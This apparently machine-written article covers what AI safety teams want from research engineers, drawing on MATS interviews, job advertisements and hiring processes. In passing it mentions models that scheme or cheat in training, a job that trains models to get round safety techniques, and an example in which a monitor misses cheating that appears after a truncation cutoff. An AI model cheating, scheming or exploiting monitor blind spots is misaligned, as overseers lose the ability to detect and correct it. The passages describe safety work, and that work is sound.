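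Intending to work without an AI assistant may not be enough. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 per cent of the people told not to use AI used it anyway. In the next, about a quarter did, despite a stricter warning. Shen and Tamkin got reliable results only after they switched to another recruitment platform and recorded people's screens.

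## What safety teams told interviewers in 2024 and 2025

Most roadmap writers reasoned about the job from the applicant's side, but MATS, the research training programme where Perez finds some of his collaborators, has twice asked the people who hire. In the winter and spring of 2024, its staff held 31 interviews of half an hour to two hours with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders, strategists, social scientists and policy experts. That May, yams (a username), Carson Jones and colleagues published the results as *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*. John Teichman of MATS held another 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025, and published an update in 2026.

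Neither study reports how many interviewees held each view, how large their teams were, or who disagreed. The 2024 interviewees spoke on condition of anonymity, and yams and colleagues present a "distilled consensus" that they don't attribute to any person or organisation. Teichman doesn't name his interviewees either, and he calls his report a synthesis of impressions. The 2024 group included funders and policy experts, so fewer than 31 people in it can have spoken for teams that hire engineers. Teichman did all the interviews, analysis and writing himself, although colleagues reviewed the report.

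MATS also has an interest in the answers. It trains people whom these teams hire, it chose whom to interview, and it asks for donations at the end of both reports. It runs a fellowship, so it benefits from the finding that teams rely on fellowships to identify good staff. But it also published less flattering findings. Interviewees told Teichman that three months is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who works well only under close supervision, and the research phase of MATS lasted ten weeks in 2024.

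### Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers

yams and colleagues describe three types of talent. They say that few people fit only one type, and that the differences shrink with experience.

Iterators run experiments on an established research agenda and learn quickly from each result. Perez is the main example. An experienced Iterator firmly predicts how an experiment will turn out and knows what to run next as soon as a GPU is free.

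Connectors create new research agendas by linking theory to experiments. Most can design and run experiments, and they choose them based on their own model of the problem. Examples include Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research.

Amplifiers understand the research well enough to do it, but contribute mainly by managing people and projects and by communicating. Most MATS staff are Amplifiers.

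| Type of organisation | What it wanted most in 2024 | What came second |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at companies that train the largest models | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Small technical organisations (fewer than 10 staff) | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Growing technical organisations (10 to 30 staff) | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

The large companies had a backlog of experiments they wanted to run, along with questions that nobody had yet turned into experiments. Small organisations usually form around one Connector's idea and need people to carry it out, so a second Connector is of little use to them. Their founders also tend to handle management until the staff reaches about 20 and they need help. University researchers, who are not in the table, also wanted Iterators most but valued Connectors more than the companies or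 small organisations did. One author later summed up many requests as 50 more Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them, and one or two Connectors.

A reader objected that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. The people who answered had already chosen their agendas, which is a good reason not to treat the table as a guide to what the field needs. The objection matters less to job seekers, because existing organisations do most of the hiring.

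### Where research engineers fit

The three types describe strengths rather than job titles, so the table has no row for research engineers. The closest category is "machine-learning engineers", the second choice at small organisations. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team thought this undervalued the role, and said the team's recent paper *Scaling Monosemanticity* would have been "completely, 100% impossible" without research engineers. The same person said that managers were the team's most important vacancy.

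One author answered that a research engineer's role is close to an Iterator's, though its technical requirements differ from a research scientist's. The author thought that people with a software background who have built their own tools for a research agenda would be well prepared for it. The author also estimated that each manager makes room for 5 to 10 more Iterators. A team starting from nothing would therefore want one or two Amplifiers and 5 to 10 Iterators, so a training programme should produce more Iterators even if a particular team is desperate for a manager.

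An Iterator, as Ryan Kidd uses the word, needs judgement about what to build next as well as the ability to build what a colleague specifies. Rogers-Smith had expected engineers to have only moderate judgement of this kind. Kidd, who co-directs MATS and edited the 2024 report, discussed the role about 18 months later with Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*. Haimes passed on a friend's worry that the field was training paralegals when it needed lawyers. Kidd disagreed with the comparison. He said he had been an Iterator himself as a doctoral student in physics, because he formed new hypotheses and tested them in new ways within theories that other people had established. He added that the Connectors who run labs say they have more ideas than people to pursue them.

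From their 2024 interviews, yams and colleagues report that virtually every role at the largest companies needs very strong software skills, and that many developers would "risk drowning" in a codebase the size of Anthropic's or OpenAI's. Good code also benefits these companies for years, since nearly everything they do runs on software they wrote themselves. Iterators could be hired from outside AI safety, but they could need six months or more of further study.

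Some of the report's advice on recognising Iterators is out of date. Between two researchers with equal time in academia and work of equal quality, yams and colleagues would pick the one with more papers or GitHub commits, but a coding agent can now produce commits all day. They also suggest that of two people with the same score on a CodeSignal programming test, the faster is the stronger Iterator, which is still reasonable if the test doesn't allow AI.

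### The skills teams couldn't find

By late 2025, interviewees were naming specific skill gaps. Teichman lists four engineering skills that they called essential at both frontier companies and safety organisations: writing code suited to different time horizons, navigating large production codebases, learning existing infrastructure quickly, and coordinating and communicating across teams. He doesn't define these skills further.

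Suppose the engineer's first task is to test whether removing certain documents from the training data makes a model flatter its users less. This test belongs in Hughes and Perez's de-risk mode. If it works and the company wants to filter the data for every future model, the engineer has to notice the change, switch to extended project mode, and write code for a longer time horizon.

To put the filter into use, the engineer has to trace where the company's code prepares its data, as in the PyTorch fixes. The company probably also has its own programs for launching jobs, storing results and scoring models. A newcomer who doesn't look for them may write a second scorer, and then nobody can compare the new results with the old ones. Other teams use the prepared data too, and if the filter also deletes a field that one of their programs reads, that program may fail a week later, and the people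 who run it won't know why.

Someone who studies alone can practise the first of these skills but has little chance to practise the others. Interviewees suggested that fellowships should give people access to a shared cluster and a large model codebase, where they would contribute through pull requests and run into the usual problems of working with others. According to Teichman, they also thought deeper technical training of the kind machine-learning bootcamps offer was still important.

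BlueDot Impact heard something similar from more than ten hiring managers in technical research, policy and communications. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* describes an engineer who has shipped good code in a demanding environment and can make sound design decisions about large codebases, turn vague requirements into a working system in an unfamiliar setting, and help a junior colleague solve a difficult bug. BlueDot describes the profile as a composite, advertises its own course on the page, and may have spoken to some of the same managers as MATS, so the page adds modest support.

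Teichman calls research taste perhaps the most essential skill and the most elusive. For him it includes scoping a project sensibly and setting priorities without constant guidance, and training doesn't reliably produce it. Haimes, who works with another fellowship, had met one or two MATS graduates with strong technical skills who weren't rigorous enough at forming a hypothesis, testing it and analysing the result. Kidd replied that selection does more than training to determine who succeeds at MATS. To encourage taste, the programme has participants write a research plan partway through, explaining what danger their work addresses and how it would help. The plan affects whether they can stay for the extension and what MATS later tells employers about them.

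### Research and implementation at frontier companies

In 2021, Jones saw the distinction between engineers and researchers disappearing. Teichman found that frontier companies instead distinguish between research roles, which explore and test ideas for making models safer, and implementation roles, which build those ideas into the systems customers use. These findings are compatible because engineers and scientists can share the research work and still hand their results to another group.

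Implementation is hard because a production model has to do many things well at once. A safety measure that reduces harmful answers mustn't make the model worse at following instructions, writing code or getting facts right. For example, suppose that new training data halves the share of harmful requests a model complies with, from 2 to 1 per cent, but raises its refusals of harmless requests from 1 to 3 per cent. A test made up only of harmful requests would show the improvement but not the extra refusals. If 1,000 of every million real requests are harmful, the change prevents 10 harmful answers and causes about 20,000 needless refusals. The implementation engineer has to remove most of the needless refusals while keeping most of the reduction in harmful answers, and then check that later changes to the model don't undo the work.

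According to Teichman, nobody can study this work outside a frontier company. It also requires senior software skills, which usually take years in industry to develop. The companies therefore mostly fill implementation roles with their existing engineers, who already know the systems and the standard for production code. Fellowship graduates are at a disadvantage no matter how good their research was. The companies do consider outsiders for research roles, especially people who have a speciality such as evaluating language models or who are strongly committed to safety.

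Job advertisements give a rough check on this division. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) covers three years of safety and security jobs on 80,000 Hours' job board, including 645 at six AI companies. The board's staff labelled 253 of the 645 as software engineering, and 111 of those as research too. So 56 per cent of the software jobs didn't have research among their main skills, which fits the idea of two tracks, though the other 44 per cent combined them. Jobs that a company fills internally may not be advertised on the board, so the real share of non-research jobs is probably higher.

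A newcomer who wants to be a research engineer should therefore aim for the research track first. Implementation may become an option after a few years at a company.

### Agents and the preference for Iterators

Some teams at frontier companies told Teichman that the way they worked had "completely changed" in three years. They were moving towards agents that build whole features autonomously. In their experience, senior engineers got far more out of these tools than junior ones, because the seniors noticed when an agent had designed something badly and could tell it what to fix. Juniors often accepted the code as it came, which left tangled code that someone had to rewrite.

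These are managers' impressions, and managers tend to remember the code they had to replace. None of the trials of AI-assisted coding compared seniors and juniors in this way, although Shen and Tamkin found that programmers who left the work to an assistant usually understood it poorly. Teichman's interviews also predate the models of 2026. Better agents may write less tangled code, but their mistakes could also be harder for juniors to spot.

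Teichman concludes that automation may raise the standard people have to meet. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years (between the end of 2027 and the end of 2030). They expected research taste, strategic judgement, dealing with people and directing AI systems to matter more. Most of the technical organisations he interviewed also thought Connectors would become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the daily work of running experiments.

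Yet when he asked what they wanted now, they still strongly preferred Iterators. These views are compatible because employers have experiments to run this year. Learners have to plan further ahead. By Mukobi's estimate, someone who began his ladder in October 2026 and studied ten hours a week would finish between early 2028 and mid-2029, when demand for junior execution may already be falling. That is a reason to spend less time on skills an agent can replace and to apply early. It is a weaker reason to try to become a Connector straight away, because the 2024 interviewees already saw plenty of aspiring Connectors, and one interviewee said that many people with big ideas don't have very good ones.

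The forecasts have little track record. In 2024, yams and colleagues found that predictions about future needs didn't consistently agree. A reader of the 2026 report asked whether anyone had checked how well the earlier one had held up, and worried that people might train as Connectors or Amplifiers for jobs that never appeared.

MATS replied that it hadn't formally assessed this, but its impression was that the three types were still sound and the emphasis was shifting. Companies still wanted Iterators, but admitted that AI would largely replace those skills within a few years. They were therefore looking for a mix of Iterator and Connector, or at least Iterators with "extreme research taste". Connectors had been less in demand before because most organisations needed only the one who founded them. MATS judged its findings "directionally correct, but subject to change" and suggested looking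 again in two years.

That answer is candid but doesn't settle the question, which would require counting how many people organisations hired for each kind of work after May 2024. Neither report has those figures. In both sets of interviews, teams wanted Iterators and had trouble finding enough managers. The two sets had the same organiser and perhaps some of the same interviewees, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be.

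### Too few people to supervise

A candidate could have every skill on the list and still not be hired, because the main constraint that technical organisations described to Teichman was a shortage of senior people who can supervise others. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of supervision drops, so an organisation that grows too quickly can overwhelm its senior researchers even when it has money for more staff. Some large organisations had people available to supervise but couldn't hire because of internal limits on headcount.

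In their 2024 study, yams and colleagues set out to investigate a common claim that a lack of research leadership was holding AI safety back, and found it only partly true. The claim applied mostly to mid-sized organisations, and even they often lacked skill with people rather than deep ideas about research. By the end of 2025, the shortage was Teichman's central finding.

The number of trained newcomers makes this worse. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a literature review, expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete research fellowships in 2026, although many programmes accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. If each new manager makes room for 5 to 10 people, as the 2024 author estimated, the field would need 200 to 500 new managers to give all of them supervised jobs. The true need is smaller, because some fellows already have jobs, found organisations, leave the field or attend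 more than one programme. But even 200 is a lot for a field that had about 300 technical staff in 2022.

Kidd told Haimes that 275 people had applied to mentor at MATS in the summer, and that it had to turn down about 80 per cent of them. He estimated that at least 100 of those rejected were good enough, and he passes their names to other programmes. He still called mentorship the main bottleneck in AI safety. Guiding a fellow for a few months is a smaller commitment than managing an employee, so there can be a surplus of mentors for fellows and a shortage of managers at the same time.

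Teichman calls the effect on hiring hyper-selectivity. Organisations look for someone who can work independently and contribute from the start, usually an experienced researcher. A weak hire uses up supervision that was already scarce.

Hiring managers put the most weight on having worked with the candidate, or on a strong recommendation from a trusted colleague who has. Teichman reports that they learn more from this than from credentials, interviews or even publications. An interview lasts a few hours and a paper has several authors, but a colleague has seen how the person reacts when a run fails and whether they ask for help in time. The manager also has to know the recommender's standards. Academic references carry little weight because, as one interviewee put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

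Interviewees proposed that mentors complete a standard assessment of each fellow's taste, speed, communication and independence at the end of a fellowship. Some wanted longer trials in realistic conditions. Others wanted shorter, four-week trials, which would produce less research but allow four or five times as many people to be assessed. MATS already gives references when employers ask whom to hire, and Kidd said it can recommend only participants it has good evidence about.

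A learner can't get such a reference from a course. The preference also favours people who can be near the researchers. Kidd called moving to the San Francisco Bay Area a "no-brainer" for anyone in the United States who wants a technical safety job, though he acknowledged that not everyone can afford it. He thought three months on a programme there or in London provides a large part of the benefit. But he recalled that many people came to the Bay in the summer of 2022 and very few got jobs.

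*What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025), an 80,000 Hours survey of 38 leaders, is more encouraging. It concludes that people often don't need ten years' experience or an unusual skill. The respondents strongly recommended publishing one's work, since employers need to know that a candidate can do the job. Several said that a course or fellowship can give talented people, or those with one to three years of relevant experience, enough background in AI, but they excluded technical research roles, so the contrast with MATS is smaller than it looks. For an engineer, public work is best seen as a way to meet people who might later vouch for it.

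### Experienced people who still couldn't get in

A separate set of interviews in 2026 suggests that many experienced professionals from other fields aren't welcome in AI safety, despite the shortage of senior people. The interviewers spoke to 18 people who were trying to move into AI safety or had already done so, and to 7 organisation leaders and practitioners who work on hiring and talent. The career changers had an average of 15 years' experience in areas such as technology, policy, law, consulting and operations. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families.

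Many described a slow and opaque hiring process. One senior professional went through eight stages in eight months, including two work tests that took eight hours in total, for a job managing a small team. Another, with ten years in product development, received the common advice to build something, but nobody could tell them what kind of project would count or whom to build it with. Seven said employers should give more useful feedback, because rejected candidates couldn't tell whether they lacked a skill or had described it badly.

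The employers had too many applications to read carefully. One organisation received 670 for a single post. Reported reading times ranged from 30 seconds to about five minutes per application. Recruiters also complained about CVs that AI had matched so closely to the advertisement that they couldn't be genuine, and some candidates couldn't discuss the experience they had listed. Even so, one hiring manager regularly found at least 20 people in a round who seemed qualified to go further.

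At one organisation, CVs were a poor guide to how well candidates did in work trials. People with impressive operations backgrounds did surprisingly badly, while someone with a less obviously relevant background did very well because they set priorities, worked thoroughly and used their own judgement. An employer who has seen this has good reason to trust a former colleague's opinion over a CV, which puts outsiders at a disadvantage because they have no former colleagues in the field.

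Seven of the 18 career changers had at some point felt unable to keep trying. Five had started their own projects or businesses, and three more were considering it. These figures are weak evidence of how often such moves fail, because most of the 18 came forward after reading an earlier article by the same interviewers about how hard it is to get in. Many were also looking for work in operations or management, which doesn't require writing a transformer. An experienced software engineer may find the move easier, because a safety team can test their skills directly. But they would face the same crowded inboxes and the same preference for people whom someone on the team already knows.

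## What research-engineer job advertisements ask for

The MATS interviewees were anonymous, but job advertisements are public. Eight advertisements from six employers in 2025 and 2026 invite research engineers to apply, and most are also open to research scientists.

- Apollo Research's *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer* (2025) had a deadline of 31 October 2025. The job is to test models for scheming, which means hiding misaligned aims from the people who oversee them.
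- Apollo Research's *Research Scientist/Engineer (Science of Scheming)* appeared by February 2026.
- METR (2026) listed its job, Member of Technical Staff, on 10 March 2026. It replaced separate listings for research engineers and scientists.
- AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, for the team that studies whether people can still oversee models reliably, had a deadline of 7 June 2026.
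- AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer*, for the team that studies AI's effects on society, closed two weeks later, on 21 June.
- Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) appeared on 23 July 2026.
- Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* has no date, but one job board dates its copy 6 March 2026.
- OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment* has no date either.

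In the table below, a skill is "required" if the employer includes it in the main list of qualifications, even as an example or one of several options. It is "preferred" if it appears only among the extras, and "not mentioned" if it appears in neither place.

| Skill | Required | Preferred | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Research, or work with a research team | 8 | 0 | 0 |
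| PyTorch or a similar library | 3: OpenAI, AISI oversight, AISI society | 0 | 5 |
| Using or supervising AI tools | 3: AISI oversight, Apollo evaluations, Apollo scheming | 0 | 5 |
| GPUs, clusters or large-scale training | 2: OpenAI, Apollo scheming | 3: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, AISI oversight | 3 |
| Communication | 2: AISI society, Apollo evaluations | 0 | 6 |
| Debugging | 1: Apollo scheming | 0 | 7 |
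| Large or shared codebases | 0 | 1: Anthropic | 7 |
| Experiment tracking | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The sample is small, and two employers appear in it twice. One more advertisement could easily change the lower rows, but probably not the first two. The advertisements were read by hand, and another reader might mark some items differently. For example, Anthropic says it greatly values communication skills, but in a general passage about the company rather than in either list.

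### How firm the requirements are

All six employers want both engineering and research skills, but they accept different evidence of them. Google DeepMind requires at least three years in software development, machine-learning engineering or machine-learning research, plus experience working with research teams. OpenAI asks for a PhD or equivalent research experience. Apollo Research welcomes self-taught candidates and doesn't require industry experience, but it wants people who have designed experiments and tested other explanations for their findings.

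The requirements can vary as much within an organisation as between organisations. *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations, DeepMind* (2026), for another safety job at Google DeepMind, requires at least five years in software development and three years in testing, maintaining or launching products, though the two periods may overlap. OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* states that applicants don't need earlier experience in safety or alignment. The AI Security Institute's *(Alignment) Research Engineer/Research Scientist* requires applicants to have finished a substantial, engineering-heavy research project in AI safety, security or alignment. A good engineer from another field could therefore apply for OpenAI's agent-safety job now, but would need to finish such a project before applying for the institute's.

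Anthropic still treats experience with clusters and complex shared codebases as only a bonus, much as Jones treated distributed systems in his 2021 post. But its main list now includes some experience of empirical AI research and some familiarity with technical safety research, neither of which Jones required.

The AI Security Institute distinguishes engineers from scientists most clearly, with a separate list of requirements for each. Engineers need to write production-quality Python, build systems that support research and understand what scientists need from them. Scientists need to write research code, propose projects and find flaws in other people's arguments. Only the scientists' list includes research taste. The institute also tells applicants it wants people anywhere between the two roles, so an engineer with good research taste would still have an advantage.

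Both kinds of applicant must be able to "build, supervise and orchestrate AI agents" while checking the quality of the work. None of the other employers states this requirement as plainly. Apollo Research wants people who keep trying new AI workflows to speed up their work, but adds that strong software skills are associated with effective execution "even in an era of AI agents".

The AI Security Institute's advertisement for the other team doesn't list experience with AI tools. Both advertisements were for the same summer, and it seems unlikely that engineers on one team mainly supervise agents while those on the other write all their code by hand. The lists probably differ because different people wrote them, so a skill's absence from one advertisement is weak evidence that the team doesn't want it.

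### What employers leave out

None of the eight advertisements mentions Git, though an engineer could hardly work on any of these teams without it. Experiment tracking is also missing, perhaps because employers assume that experienced engineers keep records, or expect to teach newcomers the team's own system in a few days. Employers may also take debugging for granted. Apollo Research mentions it only within a requirement about training language models by reinforcement learning, which asks for experience with "countless painful issues" such as GPU failures and unstable learning. Outside the eight, OpenAI asks for experience in training, evaluating or debugging large models in its advertisement for *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability*.

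Some skills are missing from research-engineer advertisements because they belong to another job. METR didn't ask for cluster skills when it advertised for research staff, but in the same month it advertised for an infrastructure engineer with at least eight years' experience of cloud systems, who keeps thousands of programs running at once and sets up GPUs for the researchers. At Apollo Research, the *Evals Software Engineer* helps researchers debug their code. A research engineer at a small organisation without such colleagues would have to do more of this work alone.

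Advertisements are also wish lists. Apollo Research doesn't expect any one person to have everything it lists, and thinks a successful candidate will probably excel at one or several items. Anthropic says candidates don't need all the skills for the job, and the AI Security Institute encourages people who are unsure to apply. These statements may bring in good candidates who would otherwise have ruled themselves out, but they also make it hard to tell which items an employer actually requires.

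Jobs with the same listed requirements can differ in how hard they are to get. Anthropic asks for the same experience in London as in San Francisco, but it was giving priority to its San Francisco teams and warned London applicants that they might not hear back unless they were an unusually strong fit. The advertisements also can't show whether successful applicants had the preferred skills or lacked some of the required ones, because none of these employers say who they hired.

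### The projects behind the lists

Several employers describe sample projects, which give a better idea of the daily work than the lists do. The last column of this table is an inference from each project.

| Project | Employer | Skills it would use |
|---|---|---|
| Train language models to get round the company's own safety techniques | Anthropic | Fine-tuning in PyTorch, GPU work, a record of every run |
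| Run reinforcement-learning experiments in which several models debate | Anthropic | Debugging on easy tasks first, cluster jobs, several seeds |
| Write scripts and prompts that produce test questions about safety | Anthropic | Many simultaneous API calls, trying the cheapest method first |
| Reproduce emergent misalignment in models that learned to cheat in training | AI Security Institute | Reimplementation, fine-tuning, a fair comparison group |
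| Build a game in which several people and AI models talk to one another | AI Security Institute | Web development, handling many users at once, clean data |
| Run the latest evaluations on each new model | METR | Shared tools, maintainable code, logs that others can read |

Only two or three of these projects involve training a model. An engineer could be very useful on the others without ever writing a transformer, which may be why five of the eight advertisements don't mention PyTorch.

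Another of the AI Security Institute's projects, described only briefly, is a benchmark for comparing how easily people can monitor the reasoning of different companies' models. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor, often a second model, reads this text and looks for signs of misbehaviour.

An engineer might begin by giving each model 1,000 tasks that it could pass by cheating. Suppose one model cheats on 100 of them, and the monitor flags 90 of those attempts along with 45 of the 900 honest ones. The monitor has caught 90 per cent of the cheating, but a third of its 135 flags are false. The engineer has to report both numbers, because a monitor that flagged every attempt would catch all the cheating but be useless.

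Suppose the program passes only the first 4,000 tokens of reasoning to the monitor, to save money. A second model also cheats 100 times, but it reasons at greater length, and in 40 of those attempts the first sign of cheating comes after the cutoff. The monitor can catch at most 60, unless it flags some of the others by luck. The second model looks much harder to monitor than the first, although the difference comes from the program's cutoff.

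Nothing crashes, and the results look like an interesting finding about the two companies. The engineer could find the mistake by reading a few of the attempts that the monitor missed and noticing that they stop mid-sentence. To know which earlier runs to repeat, they would also need a record of each run's token limit. So the project requires debugging and experiment tracking, though the institute doesn't ask for either by name.

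OpenAI comes closest to describing this kind of work as a single skill. It says the job suits someone who can start from a vague question about a model's behaviour, form a hypothesis, build and run the experiment, and "decide what the evidence supports". The same passage appears in OpenAI's advertisement for its chain-of-thought monitoring team, so it is probably standard text for the company's alignment jobs.

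### Work tests and trials

Employers publish less about how they choose between candidates. OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't describe the stages of selection in their advertisements, and Anthropic says only that all interviews are in Python. The other three employers give more detail.

| Employer | Stages |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Screening interview, take-home test of about 2.5 hours, three technical interviews, final interview with the chief executive |
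| AI Security Institute | Some or all of: review of the application, screening call, technical assessment, research interview, behavioural interview, final interview with senior leaders |
| METR | Some or all of: coding screen, take-home work tests, technical and behavioural interviews, in-person trial of about two days |

METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research* says that it judges candidates "primarily through work tests". According to METR's *Careers*, it pays for these tests and for the trial, and covers travel and lodging, though visa rules can restrict the payments. METR's general expression-of-interest form, from January 2023, still describes a trial of one to four weeks as ideal. Someone with a full-time job can probably take two days' leave for a trial, but a month would mean resigning first or asking for unpaid leave.

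A trial lets the employer see how a candidate works with the team, which matters to hiring managers who trust their own experience of a person more than a CV. It is also the best way for a newcomer to make up for not having a well-known referee. But trials take time from senior staff, who are already scarce, so only a few applicants will reach one.

Take-home tests have a different weakness now that coding agents can finish many of them. If the employer allows agents, the test measures how well candidates direct and check them. If the employer forbids agents but can't enforce the rule, honest candidates compete with people who break it. Many participants in Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies broke such a rule even though they had no job at stake.

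Employers' published rules on AI use mostly concern the written application. The AI Security Institute lets applicants use AI for support if every example is true and comes from their own experience. It treats presenting text or ideas from an AI as one's own as plagiarism, and may withdraw the application. Anthropic's advertisement links to a separate policy on candidates' use of AI. Apollo Research says it uses AI software to help screen CVs, but that a person also reads every one and staff make the final decisions. Its advertisement sets no rule on using AI in the take-home test.

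An engineer may therefore need to use agents on the job but work without them in the interview. It is safest to ask before each stage which tools are allowed, and to practise under those conditions.

### When to practise LeetCode

The Timaeus researcher's advice to practise LeetCode makes sense if an employer sets timed algorithm puzzles. A typical puzzle gives a list of numbers and asks for two that add up to a target. The obvious program tries every pair, which means about 50 million pairs for a list of 10,000 numbers. A faster program goes through the list once and stores each number in a table that it can search almost instantly. Before storing a number, it checks whether the table already contains the other number needed to reach the target, so it makes at most 10,000 checks.

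Someone who has practised will recognise the trick at once. But it rarely helps a research engineer much, because even the slow program takes only seconds on a modern computer, while an experiment may wait minutes for a hosted model or all night for a training run. The puzzle doesn't test for the mistakes more likely to lose the engineer time, such as a faulty scorer or a misplaced `await`.

Employers have reasons to use such puzzles anyway. Software can mark them at almost no cost, and every candidate gets the same question. An organisation with 670 applicants would need 335 hours to mark a take-home task from each of them, at half an hour per task. Puzzles also rule out people who can't program at all. A test that doesn't resemble the job can still be useful if people who do well on it also tend to do well at work.

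Practice makes timed coding puzzles a weaker guide to how well an engineer would do the job. Suppose two equally good engineers each have 60 free hours before applying. One solves LeetCode problems, and the other builds an evaluation in Inspect. The second learns more that a safety team could use, but an employer that relied on a timed puzzle would be more likely to hire the first.

Apollo Research says it sets no general LeetCode-style coding interviews, and that its technical interviews closely resemble the job. It suggests preparing with practical projects on evaluating language models, such as building tests for agents in Inspect. The finished code would also help with an application to the AI Security Institute, which requires a record of good work, such as publications, blog posts or other public contributions. A learner who doesn't yet know where they will apply should therefore start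 with a project, and practise LeetCode-style problems only once an employer they have chosen says it will use them.
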